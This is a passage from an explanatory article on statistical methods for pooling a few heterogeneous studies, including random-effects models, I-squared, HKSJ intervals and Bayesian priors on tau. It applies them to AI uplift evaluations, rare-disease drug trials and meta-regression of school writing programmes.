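# Drawing Conclusions About Dangerous AI Capabilities from a Few Dissimilar Studies

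## Uplift studies and the statistics of pooling

A dangerous-capability study tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something that could cause serious harm, or can help a person do it. Typical subjects are biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer networks. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the AI models behind chatbots. Several developers have published safety frameworks based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a company must apply stronger safeguards. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and that laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations.

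Many of these decisions depend on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Researchers usually compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack, over what public tools already allow. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the word: the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, the UK government's AI institute focuses on bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between one version of a model and the next. Two figures for "uplift"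 may therefore measure very different things, so averaging them can be misleading.

### Four kinds of study

In a question benchmark, an AI model answers a fixed set of questions without a human user, and the score measures what the model knows. By early 2025 these scores were already high. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. These scores don't show whether a beginner could turn such answers into working laboratory technique.

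In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model to find out whether such help is obtainable at all. Gupta and colleagues think it valuable for that purpose, but they add that red-teaming alone gives no stable basis for deciding whether non-experts in general do better with the model than without it.

In a planning exercise, participants write a plan for a harmful act, some with AI and some without, and experts grade the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. Nobody carries the plans out, so the graders' estimates of their chance of success are untested. Gupta and colleagues ran such an exercise with 527 participants and calculated uplift separately for people writing a plan from scratch and people revising an existing one. In at least one domain, the two figures moved in opposite directions. A single study with one AI model and one pool of recruits can therefore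 produce conflicting estimates of uplift.

Laboratory trials measure how well people do the physical work on safe stand-ins for the dangerous task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the largest such trial so far, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from three leading companies.

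Planning exercises and laboratory trials can both be run as randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. Benchmarks and red-teaming have no comparison group, so they can't measure uplift on their own. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone. Suppose people alone score 40 points, people with AI score 60 and the AI alone scores 70. The uplift is 20 points, but working with people lowers the AI's score by 10, which a study without the third condition would miss.

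### Why there are so few

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in the summer of 2025 about 16 uplift studies, not all of them about dangerous tasks. Nine of the studies were published, four were under review, and three will probably never appear, for commercial or security reasons. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite repeated invitations, which Paskov and colleagues attribute to limits on what company staff may disclose. Missing studies are in one respect worse than small ones, because if companies hold back their most alarming or their dullest results, the average of the published results will be biased, and outsiders cannot tell in which direction.

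Trials are also slow and expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR's post argues that skilled staff are the real bottleneck, and it puts the cost of building LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark, even higher, at $2.9 million. The comparison is fair but leaves out reuse. Researchers can run a finished benchmark again on next month's model, whereas a trial needs new participants each time. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial.

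Sometimes the AI model changes in the middle of a study. One of Paskov's interviewees, who was working on a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that a model had begun refusing many more requests, though it was nominally the same model. If that happens unnoticed over three months, early and late participants have used different products.

### Turning a result into an effect size

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, describes pooling (or meta-analysis) as a two-stage process. Analysts first express each study's result as an effect size, one number on a scale that all the studies share. Then they take a weighted average of these effect sizes.

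Suppose 12 of 40 people complete a laboratory task with AI, and 8 of another 40 complete it with the internet alone. The success rates are 30% and 20%, so the risk ratio, which is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it, is 1.5. The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the event is often an illness or a death. Some researchers instead compare odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The odds are 12 to 28 with AI and 8 to 32 without, which gives an odds ratio of 1.71. Anyone who reads 1.71 as a risk ratio will overstate the effect.

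Analysts typically take the natural logarithm of ratios, as Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023) note in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, so that a doubling (0.69) and a halving (−0.69) are equally far from zero. A ratio of 1.5 becomes 0.41.

Every effect size comes with a standard error, which is the standard deviation the estimate would show if researchers could repeat the same study many times. For the logarithm of the risk ratio it follows from the counts:

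√(1/12 − 1/40 + 1/8 − 1/40) = 0.40

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back to ratios gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 3.3. The results from eighty participants are therefore consistent with AI making success nearly a third less likely, and also with AI tripling the success rate. Four times as many participants with the same success rates would halve the standard error to 0.20.

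When the outcome is a score, the usual effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. For example, if two groups of 20 people each average 62 points with AI and 54 without, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 16, the difference is 8/16, or 0.5. Small samples exaggerate this figure slightly, so Hedges' correction multiplies it by 1 − 3/(4 × 38 − 1), where 38 is the number of participants minus two. This gives a g of 0.49, with a standard error of about 0.32.

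The unit g can be misleading because it depends on how much participants' scores vary. If the participants had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the same eight-point gain would have given a g of 0.98. A study of screened biology students and a study of the general public can therefore report very different values of g for the same improvement in marks.

### The random-effects model

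The simplest way to pool studies is to assume that they all estimate one true effect and that their results differ only by chance. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, compare this to several people measuring the height of the same wall. The assumption is hard to believe for uplift studies, which use different AI models, tasks and participants, and whose comparison groups may have anything from a basic search engine to a human expert.

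The random-effects model is a statistical model in which each study has a true effect of its own. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, write it in two lines:

y_j ~ Normal(θ_j, s_j²)

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

In the upper line, y_j is the observed result of study j. It varies around the study's true effect θ_j (theta) with variance s_j², the square of the standard error, which analysts by convention treat as known. In the lower line, the true effects vary around an overall mean μ (mu) with variance τ². Tau (τ), the standard deviation of the true effects, measures heterogeneity, meaning real differences in effect size between studies, beyond chance. It is in the same units as the effect size. On the logarithmic scale, a tau of 0.22 means that a study one standard deviation above the mean has a true ratio about 1.25 times the typical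 one.

To estimate μ, each study receives the weight

w_j = 1/(s_j² + τ²)

and the pooled average is the sum of w_j × y_j divided by the sum of the weights. Its standard error is one over the square root of that sum of weights. Here are three invented studies, with results in Hedges' g:

| | Result | Standard error | Share of weight if tau = 0 | Share of weight if tau = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
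| Study A (large) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 76% | 40% |
| Study B (medium) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 19% | 35% |
| Study C (small) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 5% | 25% |
| Pooled average | | | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Its standard error | | | 0.09 | 0.32 |

With tau at zero the weights are 100, 25 and 6.25, so study A gets 76% of the total. A tau of 0.5 adds 0.25 to each study's variance, which is more than any of the original variances, and the weights become 3.85, 3.45 and 2.44. This is reasonable, because if true effects vary a lot, even a perfect measurement of one of them is only one draw from the distribution. But the average has doubled although none of the results changed. Cochrane (2022) warns in its training slides that fixed-effect and random-effects analyses give different answers when results are related to study size, as they are here. If small studies also tend to be less careful, a random-effects average gives the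 worst evidence more weight than a fixed-effect average would.

Analysts have to estimate tau from the scatter of the results, and three studies are too few to estimate it well. The usual formula gives 0.29 for the invented studies, but a guess of 0 or 0.5 would not be absurd. Because tau is so uncertain, analysts need wider confidence intervals or a prior, which is a statement of which values of tau were plausible before the data came in.

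### What I-squared does and does not measure

Published meta-analyses often describe heterogeneity with I-squared, the percentage of the observed variation between results that comes from heterogeneity rather than chance. It is based on Q, the sum of the studies' squared distances from the average calculated with tau at zero, where each distance is measured in units of that study's standard error. If chance were the only source of variation, Q would be close to the number of studies minus one. I-squared is the amount by which Q exceeds that number, divided by Q. For the three invented studies, Q is 6.29, so I-squared is (6.29 − 2)/6.29, or 68%.

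I-squared can be 68% even when the effects differ very little. If all three results and all three standard errors were ten times smaller, the results would be 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09, and hardly anyone would care about the differences between them, but I-squared would still be 68%. Standard errors that small would take roughly a hundred times as many participants.

I-squared compares heterogeneity with chance error, so it rises as studies get larger. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, using 70 trials of a treatment for heart attacks. I-squared was 18.6% in the real data. When they simulated the same trials with 64 times the precision and the same underlying heterogeneity, it rose to 96.0%. The estimates of tau squared varied between 0.008 and 0.028 with no systematic trend.

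The reverse case is probably more dangerous for uplift research. If tau is 0.3 and a typical standard error is 0.6, as it might be in a small laboratory trial, I-squared is around 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36), or 20%. A reader could take that as a sign that the studies agree, when they are too imprecise to show how much they disagree. I-squared can also be substantially biased when there are few studies, as von Hippel (2015) showed in *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*. Even with 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine, the values that Higgins and López-López (2026) got in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* ranged from 47% to 94%, depending on which definition they used. Higgins, who helped devise the index, and López-López advise reporting tau when the question is how much effects differ. A prediction interval expresses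 tau in a more readable form, as the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would be expected to fall.

### Moderators

A moderator is a feature of studies that may explain why their results differ, such as the AI model used, the participants' training or the time allowed. Researchers can look for moderators with meta-regression, a regression in which each data point is one study's result.

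Randomisation within each trial does not prevent confounding in comparisons between trials, because chance did not decide which trials used the newer AI model. Brini and Leung therefore class every comparison between studies as observational, and they cite a rule of thumb of at least ten studies for each moderator. If the trials with the newest models also gave people the most time, no regression can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the extra time.

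A spurious moderator finding is an apparent explanation that reflects only chance or another feature correlated with the moderator. Such findings are easy to produce from a small set of studies. If two of four studies found large effects and two found small ones, an irrelevant feature shared by two of the four has a one-in-six chance of marking exactly the two with large effects, because there are six ways to pick two studies from four. An analyst who tries ten such features, all unrelated to each other, has an 84% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. Permutation tests, which shuffle a feature among the studies to see how often chance produces an equally good fit, can expose these flukes if the analyst discloses all ten attempts.

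Studies of drugs, school lessons and AI all raise the same three questions: what is the average effect, why do the results differ, and what should somebody decide? Some of these may be easier to answer than others. A company with a model ready for release has to choose its safeguards even if the average effect is uncertain and nobody can explain why the results differ.

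## Rare-disease drugs judged on two trials

Drug regulators have long had to make such choices on very few studies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally looked for two convincing trials before it approved a drug. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026), who both held senior posts at the agency, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that it would by default accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as animal studies or results for related drugs. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former officials had concerns about how the FDA developed and announced the policy. Another drawback is that checking whether a drug's effect varies from trial to trial requires at least two trials, and even two barely allow it.

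Friede and colleagues used five pairs of randomised trials in rare conditions to examine how well the usual methods work with two trials. Three pairs had supported FDA approvals: romiplostim for a bleeding disorder, Mozobil for collecting stem cells from cancer patients, and Krystexxa for severe gout. The other two came from reviews of riluzole for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and of drugs against organ rejection in children with liver transplants. The official documents for the three approvals contain no formal meta-analysis, so Friede and colleagues calculated the pooled results below.

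### Estimating tau from two results

All five outcomes are yes-or-no events, which the researchers expressed as log odds ratios. The best-known estimate of tau comes from DerSimonian and Laird, who published it in 1986. With exactly two trials its main competitors give the same answer:

τ² = [(y₁ − y₂)² − s₁² − s₂²] / 2

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two results, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors. If both trials had the same true effect, the squared gap between their results would still average s₁² + s₂² by chance. Heterogeneity adds 2τ² to that average, one τ² for each trial. The formula therefore subtracts s₁² + s₂² from the squared gap and halves the rest. If the answer is negative, analysts set it to zero.

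In the romiplostim trials, the odds ratios for needing rescue medication were 0.27 and 0.13, so the drug looked about twice as effective in one trial as in the other. On the log scale, the squared gap is about 0.56, which is less than the sum of the squared standard errors, about 0.67, so the estimate of tau is zero. Yet one trial enrolled patients without a spleen and the other enrolled patients who still had theirs, so it would be somewhat of a coincidence if the true effects were identical. A zero estimate means only that the gap was smaller than chance produces on average, which happens easily when both trials are small.

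### Three intervals for the average

The DerSimonian-Laird interval uses the estimate of tau in the random-effects weights and extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the pooled average. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and would be right if tau were known. With two trials, the estimate of tau is close to a guess, and the interval ignores that uncertainty.

Hartung and Knapp, and independently Sidik and Jonkman, proposed an alternative, the HKSJ interval, which changes both ingredients. It multiplies the usual standard error by the square root of

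q = [w₁(y₁ − m)² + w₂(y₂ − m)²] / (k − 1)

where m is the pooled average, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and k is the number of studies, here two. A q of 1 means that the results scatter about as much as their weights imply. The interval also replaces 1.96 with a quantile of Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For two trials that quantile is 12.7.

The multiplier is so large because two results provide only one piece of information about their scatter, the gap between them. For two equally precise trials, the HKSJ standard error is exactly half that gap. Sometimes the two results are nearly equal by chance, and half the gap then greatly understates the real uncertainty. To contain the true value 95% of the time despite these cases, the interval needs a multiplier of 12.7. The multiplier falls quickly with more studies, to 4.3 for three and 2.3 for ten.

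With two equally precise trials, HKSJ can rule out a zero effect only if their results differ by less than about 16% of their average, however large the trials are. For example, two trials of 100,000 people each might find log odds ratios of 0.5 and 0.7. Either one would be overwhelming evidence by itself, but the pooled HKSJ interval runs from an odds ratio of 0.5 to one of 6.5.

The modified Knapp-Hartung interval is the same as HKSJ except that q may not fall below 1, so its standard error is never smaller than the usual one, even when the results agree more closely than expected.

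The three methods disagree most about Krystexxa. The outcome was a reaction to the infusion, and the odds ratios were 6.55 and 7.77. Neither result was significant on its own, since the trials' confidence intervals ran from 0.78 to 55 and from 0.94 to 65. The log odds ratios are 1.88 and 2.05, the estimate of tau is zero, and the pooled log odds ratio is about 1.97. Each interval is 1.97 plus or minus the standard error times the multiplier, converted back to an odds ratio:

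| Interval | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DerSimonian-Laird, normal quantile | 0.765 | 1.96 | 1.6 to 32 |
| HKSJ | 0.089 | 12.7 | 2.3 to 22 |
| Modified Knapp-Hartung | 0.765 | 12.7 | 0.0004 to 119,000 |

The HKSJ interval is narrower than the normal one, although the method was designed to allow for more uncertainty. This happened only because the two results are 0.17 apart, much closer than would usually be expected with standard errors of about 1.08. The modified interval corrects this, but it runs from an odds ratio of 0.0004 to one of 119,000, which is too wide to be useful.

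The liver-transplant example fails in a different way. Each of the two trials randomised about 80 children and found a statistically significant effect on acute rejection. Their results differed enough to make the estimate of tau positive. With two trials and a positive estimate, q is always 1, so HKSJ and its modified version give the same interval, which on the log scale is 6.5 times as wide as the normal interval. This interval for the pooled odds ratio runs from about 0 to 129, so the pooled effect is not statistically significant, even though the effect in each trial was.

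| Treatment | Outcome | Each trial significant alone? | Estimate of tau | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-rejection drugs | Acute rejection | Yes | Above zero | HKSJ and modified intervals inconclusive |
| Riluzole | Death within 12 months | Yes | Zero | HKSJ and modified intervals much wider than the Bayesian ones |
| Romiplostim | Need for rescue medication | Yes | Zero | HKSJ and modified intervals too wide to interpret |
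| Mozobil | Success in mobilising stem cells | Yes | Zero | HKSJ conclusive, modified interval not |
| Krystexxa | Infusion reaction | No | Zero | HKSJ narrower than normal, modified interval absurdly wide |

Adding a third trial doesn't necessarily help. Slides from GMDS, a German society for medical statistics and informatics, describe three trials of the prostate cancer treatment sipuleucel-T with fever as the outcome. All three results were significant, two of them with p-values below 0.001, but the pooled HKSJ result was not.

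These results are partly defensible. Two significant trials are evidence that a treatment worked in two places, while a random-effects average estimates its effect across all the places where somebody might have tried it. A careful person can be convinced that the treatment worked in both trials and still be unsure about the average. That doubt would justify a somewhat wider interval, but hardly an upper limit of 129.

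### How often the methods fail

Friede and colleagues also simulated pairs of trials with a known tau and recorded how often the estimate came out as zero:

| People in the two trials | True tau 0 | True tau 0.2 | True tau 0.5 | True tau 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 68% | 62% | 47% | 29% |
| 100 and 100 | 68% | 52% | 29% | 15% |
| 400 and 400 | 68% | 34% | 16% | 8% |
| 25 and 400 | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |

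When the true tau was 0.5, which is substantial on this scale, the estimate from two trials of 25 people was zero in 47% of simulations. When there was no heterogeneity, it was zero in 68%. An estimate of zero is therefore only about one and a half times as likely when the true effects are identical as when they differ substantially, so it is very weak evidence that they are identical.

The simulations assumed a standard error of 0.4 for a trial of 25 people. In a real trial with 25 people split into two groups, the log odds ratio has a standard error of at least 0.8. A standard error of 0.8 raises the chance of a false zero from 47% to 60%.

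The simulations also measured coverage, the share of simulations in which an interval contains the true average. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but the normal interval could fall short even when tau was only 0.1. For two equally precise trials, the formulas imply that coverage falls towards a worst case of 70% as heterogeneity comes to dominate chance error. A reported 95% interval would then miss the true average about 30% of the time, six times the stated 5%.

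HKSJ intervals had about the right coverage when the trials were of similar size. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) simulated sets of 2 to 11 trials, some with trials ten times as large as others. Coverage dropped below 95% when sizes varied, most of all with few trials. The modified interval mostly prevented this, but with two trials the intervals were enormous, which pushed coverage well above 95%. According to both papers, no method that uses no prior is satisfactory for two trials.

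The modified interval can be very wide even when large trials agree. In *Investigating the heterogeneity of "study twins"*, Röver and Friede (2023) pooled two trials of a drug for chronic lung disease that followed almost the same plan. In both trials, patients on the drug could breathe out about 100 millilitres more air in one second than patients on a placebo. The normal interval for the pooled gain ran from 81 to 125 millilitres and the HKSJ interval from 34 to 173. The modified interval ran from −38 to 244, so it did not exclude harm.

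### A prior on tau

Friede and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis for two trials. It needs a prior for tau, and for the average they use a flat prior, which favours no value over another. For each possible value of tau, a computer calculates the pooled average and standard error as if that value were correct, then weights the result by how well the value fits both the prior and the observed gap. The weighted mixture of these results is the posterior, which describes how plausible each value of the average is given the data and the priors. The 95% credible interval is the range that holds 95% of the posterior.

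Their prior for tau is half-normal, which is a bell curve centred on zero with the negative half cut off. Small values are the most probable, and a scale parameter sets how fast the probability falls as tau increases. For Krystexxa, a scale of 0.5 gives a credible interval for the odds ratio of roughly 1.4 to 37, and a scale of 1.0 gives roughly 1.0 to 49. Both are somewhat wider than the normal interval, but a doctor could use either.

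In the simulations, these intervals were much shorter than the HKSJ and modified ones, and their coverage was good as long as the true tau was in the range that is likely under the prior. With a scale of 0.5, coverage was reasonable for a tau of up to 0.5 and fell considerably beyond that. The method can also be too cautious. In the riluzole example, both trials were significant, but the Bayesian intervals still included an odds ratio of 1.

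Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, explain the choice of a 0.5 scale by translating tau into differences that a doctor can judge. If tau is 0.5, 95% of true odds ratios lie within a factor of 2.7 of the typical one. If tau is 1, the factor is 7.1, and two trials picked at random would typically differ by a factor of 2.6. Differences that large between trials of one treatment are hard to believe, though not impossible. A half-normal prior with scale 0.5 gives them a small chance, with a median of 0.34 and just under 5% of its probability above 1. With a scale of 1.0, the median is 0.67 and about 32% of the probability lies above 1, which suits an analyst who thinks very large differences are a real possibility.

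These scales apply only to logarithms of ratios. For the lung trials, whose results were in millilitres, Röver and Friede tried scales of 10, 20 and 50.

### Learning the prior from past meta-analyses

A prior can come from past data as well as from judgement. An agency that pools trials every month can look up how much results varied between trials in its earlier meta-analyses. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses treatments for the German health system, has good reason to do so, since it often has few trials to pool. Seide, Röver and Friede (2018), in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, searched 521 of its documents and extracted 40 meta-analyses. Of these, 21 pooled only two studies, and another 10 pooled three.

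Röver, Sturtz and colleagues (2022), in *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis*, fitted one statistical model to all 131 studies in the 40 meta-analyses. Estimating tau separately in each meta-analysis and plotting the results would have given a misleading picture, because many of the estimates would be false zeros. In their model, each meta-analysis has its own average and its own tau, and the 40 taus come from a half-normal distribution whose scale is estimated from the data. A meta-analysis of two small trials therefore contributes very little, rather than counting as a confident zero.

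The estimated scale was 0.22. The predicted tau for the next meta-analysis of this kind has a median of 0.14 and a 95% chance of being below 0.46. The researchers advise rounding upwards because too small a tau makes an analyst overconfident, while too large a tau only widens the interval.

Other collections give different answers, so the choice of collection matters. For log odds ratios in Cochrane's database of medical reviews, Röver, Bender and colleagues cite a distribution with a median of 0.28 and a 5% chance of a tau above 1.16. HTA ESIG (2025), an interest group of statisticians who work on health assessments, complained that IQWiG had not shared the database behind its prior. The group also objected that IQWiG uses the same prior for different kinds of outcome, although trials tend to agree more closely about survival than about how patients say they feel.

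### What two trials add to the prior

RESPIRE 1 and RESPIRE 2, two trials of the inhaled antibiotic ciprofloxacin for a chronic lung disease, show how little a pair of results can change a prior on tau. The trials had the same entry criteria and tested the same two dosing schedules. The outcome was the rate of flare-ups with the drug divided by the rate without it. For the 14-day schedule, the ratio was 0.61 in RESPIRE 1 and 0.83 in RESPIRE 2, and only the first was significant. For the 28-day schedule, the ratios were 0.98 and 0.55, and only the second was significant. Each schedule had one significant result in two trials, so counting significant trials would not have settled whether either schedule worked.

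Röver and Friede analysed both schedules with two priors:

| | Tau, median | Tau, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, scale 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 to 0.49 |
| After the 14-day results | 0.15 | 0 to 0.49 |
| After the 28-day results | 0.23 | 0 to 0.51 |
| Prior, scale 0.5 | 0.34 | 0 to 0.98 |
| After the 14-day results | 0.25 | 0 to 0.80 |
| After the 28-day results | 0.37 | 0 to 0.92 |

The results moved the median a little and left the ranges mostly unchanged. After reading both trials, an analyst who started with a scale of 0.5 and one who started with 0.25 would disagree about tau much as they did before.

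For Krystexxa, the observed gap is only about 1.4 times as likely if tau is 0 as if tau is 1, while the half-normal prior with scale 0.5 favours 0 over 1 by more than seven to one. Most of the final preference for small values of tau comes from the prior, because two imprecise results are weak evidence about whether the true effects are identical or very different.

### Does the prior smuggle in opinion?

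A sceptic could fairly say that this replaces evidence with opinion. The pooled rate ratio for the 14-day schedule is 0.72 under every method, but its interval depends heavily on what the analyst assumes:

| Method | 95% interval for the rate ratio |
|---|---|
| DerSimonian-Laird, normal quantile | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| Bayesian, scale 0.25 | 0.47 to 1.08 |
| Bayesian, scale 0.5 | 0.37 to 1.36 |
| HKSJ and modified Knapp-Hartung | 0.10 to 5.11 |

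The result in the first row indicates that the drug works, and the other three are inconclusive. A company and a sceptical reviewer could each choose a respectable method that gives the answer they prefer.

The other methods also make assumptions about tau, so the objection applies to them too. When the estimate of tau is zero, the normal interval is calculated as if the trials had exactly the same true effect, which is a stronger assumption than any half-normal prior. Making no assumption doesn't work either. Without a prior, the 95% confidence interval for tau in the 14-day comparison reaches about 7, a value at which true rate ratios could differ from the typical one by a factor of nearly a million. No lung specialist believes this is possible, so a method that allows for it leaves out something everybody knows.

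A prior at least makes the assumption explicit, so others can dispute it. It deserves trust only if the analyst chose it before seeing the results, and Röver, Bender and colleagues hope that agreed defaults will help prevent suspicions of tweaking. A serious objection remains, because the conclusion may change between two defensible priors. When it does, the analysis has not settled the question, and analysts should report both answers.

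### Borrowing from subgroups

In *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies*, Huang, Röver and Friede (2026) propose a newer method that also uses the separate results most trials publish for groups such as men and women. Two trials with two subgroups each provide four results. The method estimates tau from the scatter of all four, compares this with the ordinary estimate from the two whole trials, and keeps the larger one. If the subgroup estimate is larger, the interval uses three degrees of freedom instead of one, and the multiplier drops from 12.7 to 3.2.

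For each trial, the analyst picks the subgroup split with the biggest difference, for example by sex in one trial and by age in the other. This choice is deliberately biased, because the aim is to avoid false zeros and an estimate of tau that is somewhat too high is the safer mistake. It would be bad practice in a search for groups that respond differently to a drug. In simulations, the subgroup estimates were zero at most about half as often as the ordinary ones. The intervals were clearly shorter than HKSJ intervals when heterogeneity was moderate to large, and their coverage was above 95%.

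The researchers also tried the method on another outcome of the RESPIRE trials, the time to a patient's first flare-up. For the 14-day schedule, the HKSJ interval for the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly flare-ups occur with and without the drug, ran from 0.03 to 16. One version of the subgroup method narrowed this to between 0.26 and 1.8. The method helps only when results vary enough between subgroups, and for the 28-day schedule the subgroup estimate of tau was also zero, so the method reverted to one degree of freedom and gave an interval from 0.14 to 3.5.

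A more serious problem, at least outside medicine, is that differences between men and women in one trial are not the same as differences between trials. In an uplift study, all subgroups typically use the same AI models, work on the same tasks and have the same graders. If differences in models, tasks and graders cause most of the variation between studies, comparing subgroups of participants will not reveal it, and the subgroup estimate of that variation could be too low.

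### Do medical priors suit AI studies?

A prior built from IQWiG's reports is probably too narrow for uplift research, because uplift studies of the same question differ much more from one another than the trials IQWiG pools. Those trials test one treatment against comparable alternatives, and IQWiG's reviewers reject sets that look too different to combine. Results vary even less between trials that follow the same plan. Röver and Friede collected 26 pairs of such twin trials from a leading medical journal, and the 13 pairs with results on a log scale had a tau of only about 0.05, although journals may prefer to publish pairs that agree.

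A scale of 0.5 for log ratios therefore looks like a sensible minimum for AI, and 1.0 is easy to defend. One AI model could plausibly make no difference to a hard task while a later one multiplies the success rate by five. If the prior is too narrow to allow for such differences, the credible interval will be too short, and two studies don't provide enough data to correct it.

For studies that report Hedges' g, psychology is a better guide than medicine. Röver, Bender and colleagues cite 189 estimates of tau from reviews in a psychology journal, with a median of 0.20 and a 95th percentile of 0.66. Each tau was estimated separately, and some estimates are presumably zero when the true value is not, so the true values may be higher. A half-normal prior with scale 0.5 has a median of 0.34 and would cover most of that range. Nobody can yet build an equivalent prior from uplift research, because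 that would take dozens of meta-analyses and the field has only a handful of studies.

The choice of prior matters more when successes are rare. Pateras, Nikolakopoulos and Roes (2020), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse-event meta-analysis*, note that Bayesian results are particularly sensitive to the prior on heterogeneity when small trials record few or no events. Laboratory trials with beginners can easily record few or no successes, and the same sensitivity arises when researchers pool several tasks within one trial.

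A prior on tau also can't account for changes in AI models. Krystexxa is the same drug in both of its trials, so it makes sense to treat the trials' true effects as scattered around a fixed average. If each generation of AI models gives more help than the last, a random-effects analysis will count that trend as heterogeneity, and its average will describe a typical past model. Two studies can't reveal such a trend, because any feature that differs between them will perfectly explain the gap in their results. Testing whether a feature moderates the effect requires more studies.

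## School writing programmes: testing whether a study feature explains the results

Some schools have pupils write about the subjects they are studying, on the theory that explaining something in writing helps people learn it. Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson (2004), in *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement*, pooled 48 such programmes and found a small average benefit. They reported larger benefits in longer programmes and in those that prompted pupils to reflect on their own thinking, and smaller benefits in grades 6 to 8 and where the writing assignments were long.

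*A Comparison of Procedures to Test for Moderators in Mixed-Effects Meta-Regression Models* (Viechtbauer, López-López and colleagues, 2015) used the finding about programme length to compare statistical tests. It covered 46 studies, after leaving out two that didn't report how long the programme lasted. Each study compared the achievement of pupils who did extra writing with that of pupils who had conventional lessons, and the difference was measured in Hedges' g. The studies had between 16 and 542 pupils, and the programmes ran for 1 to 24 weeks.

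Programme length may explain some of the variation in results, but clearly not all of it. The six programmes that lasted one week have a simple average of 0.04, and the four that lasted 19 weeks or more average 0.51. But results for the eleven that lasted 15 weeks range from −0.07 to 1.46, and with that much scatter an upward slope could also be luck.

### The meta-regression equation

Meta-regression fits a line through the results and allows for real differences between studies that the line does not explain. With one moderator, the equation is

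y_j = β₀ + β₁x_j + u_j + e_j

Here y_j is the result of study j, and x_j is its moderator value, the programme's length in weeks. The intercept β₀ (beta) is the expected effect at a length of zero, and the slope β₁ is the change in the expected effect for each extra week. The chance error e_j has variance s_j², as in the random-effects model. The term u_j is the distance between the study's true effect and the line, and its variance is τ². With several moderators, the equation has one slope for each: β₁x_j1 + … + β_p x_jp, where p is the number of moderators, not a p-value. With no moderators, it reduces to the random-effects model.

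Tau now measures only residual heterogeneity, the differences that remain between studies with the same moderator value. If tau shrinks when the analyst adds a moderator, the moderator accounts for some of the heterogeneity. Higgins's training slides, *Explaining heterogeneity*, give an example from the 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine. The vaccine cut cases by about three-quarters in a British trial but had no visible effect in a Madras trial. When Higgins adds each trial's distance from the equator as a moderator, tau squared falls from 0.313 to 0.076, so latitude accounts for 76% of the variance between trials.

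With the same weights w_j as in a random-effects average, the standard error of the slope is

1 / √(sum of w_j × (x_j − x̄)²)

where x̄ is the weighted average length. The slope is therefore more precise when there are more studies, when the studies are larger, and when their lengths differ more. A larger tau lowers every weight and makes the slope less precise.

### Seven estimates of tau, seven p-values

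The usual test of a moderator divides the slope by its standard error and compares the answer with the normal distribution. Anything beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant at the 5% level. For the writing studies, the slope is about 0.015, so ten extra weeks go with a benefit that is 0.15 standard deviations larger. Whether this is significant depends on how the analyst estimates tau. Viechtbauer and colleagues tried seven published methods:

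| Method of estimating tau | Tau | Standard error of slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-Schmidt | 0.19 | 0.0070 | 0.036 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.20 | 0.0071 | 0.037 |
| DerSimonian-Laird | 0.21 | 0.0072 | 0.039 |
| Restricted maximum likelihood | 0.21 | 0.0073 | 0.040 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.23 | 0.0077 | 0.045 |
| Hedges | 0.25 | 0.0081 | 0.051 |
| Sidik-Jonkman | 0.29 | 0.0087 | 0.063 |

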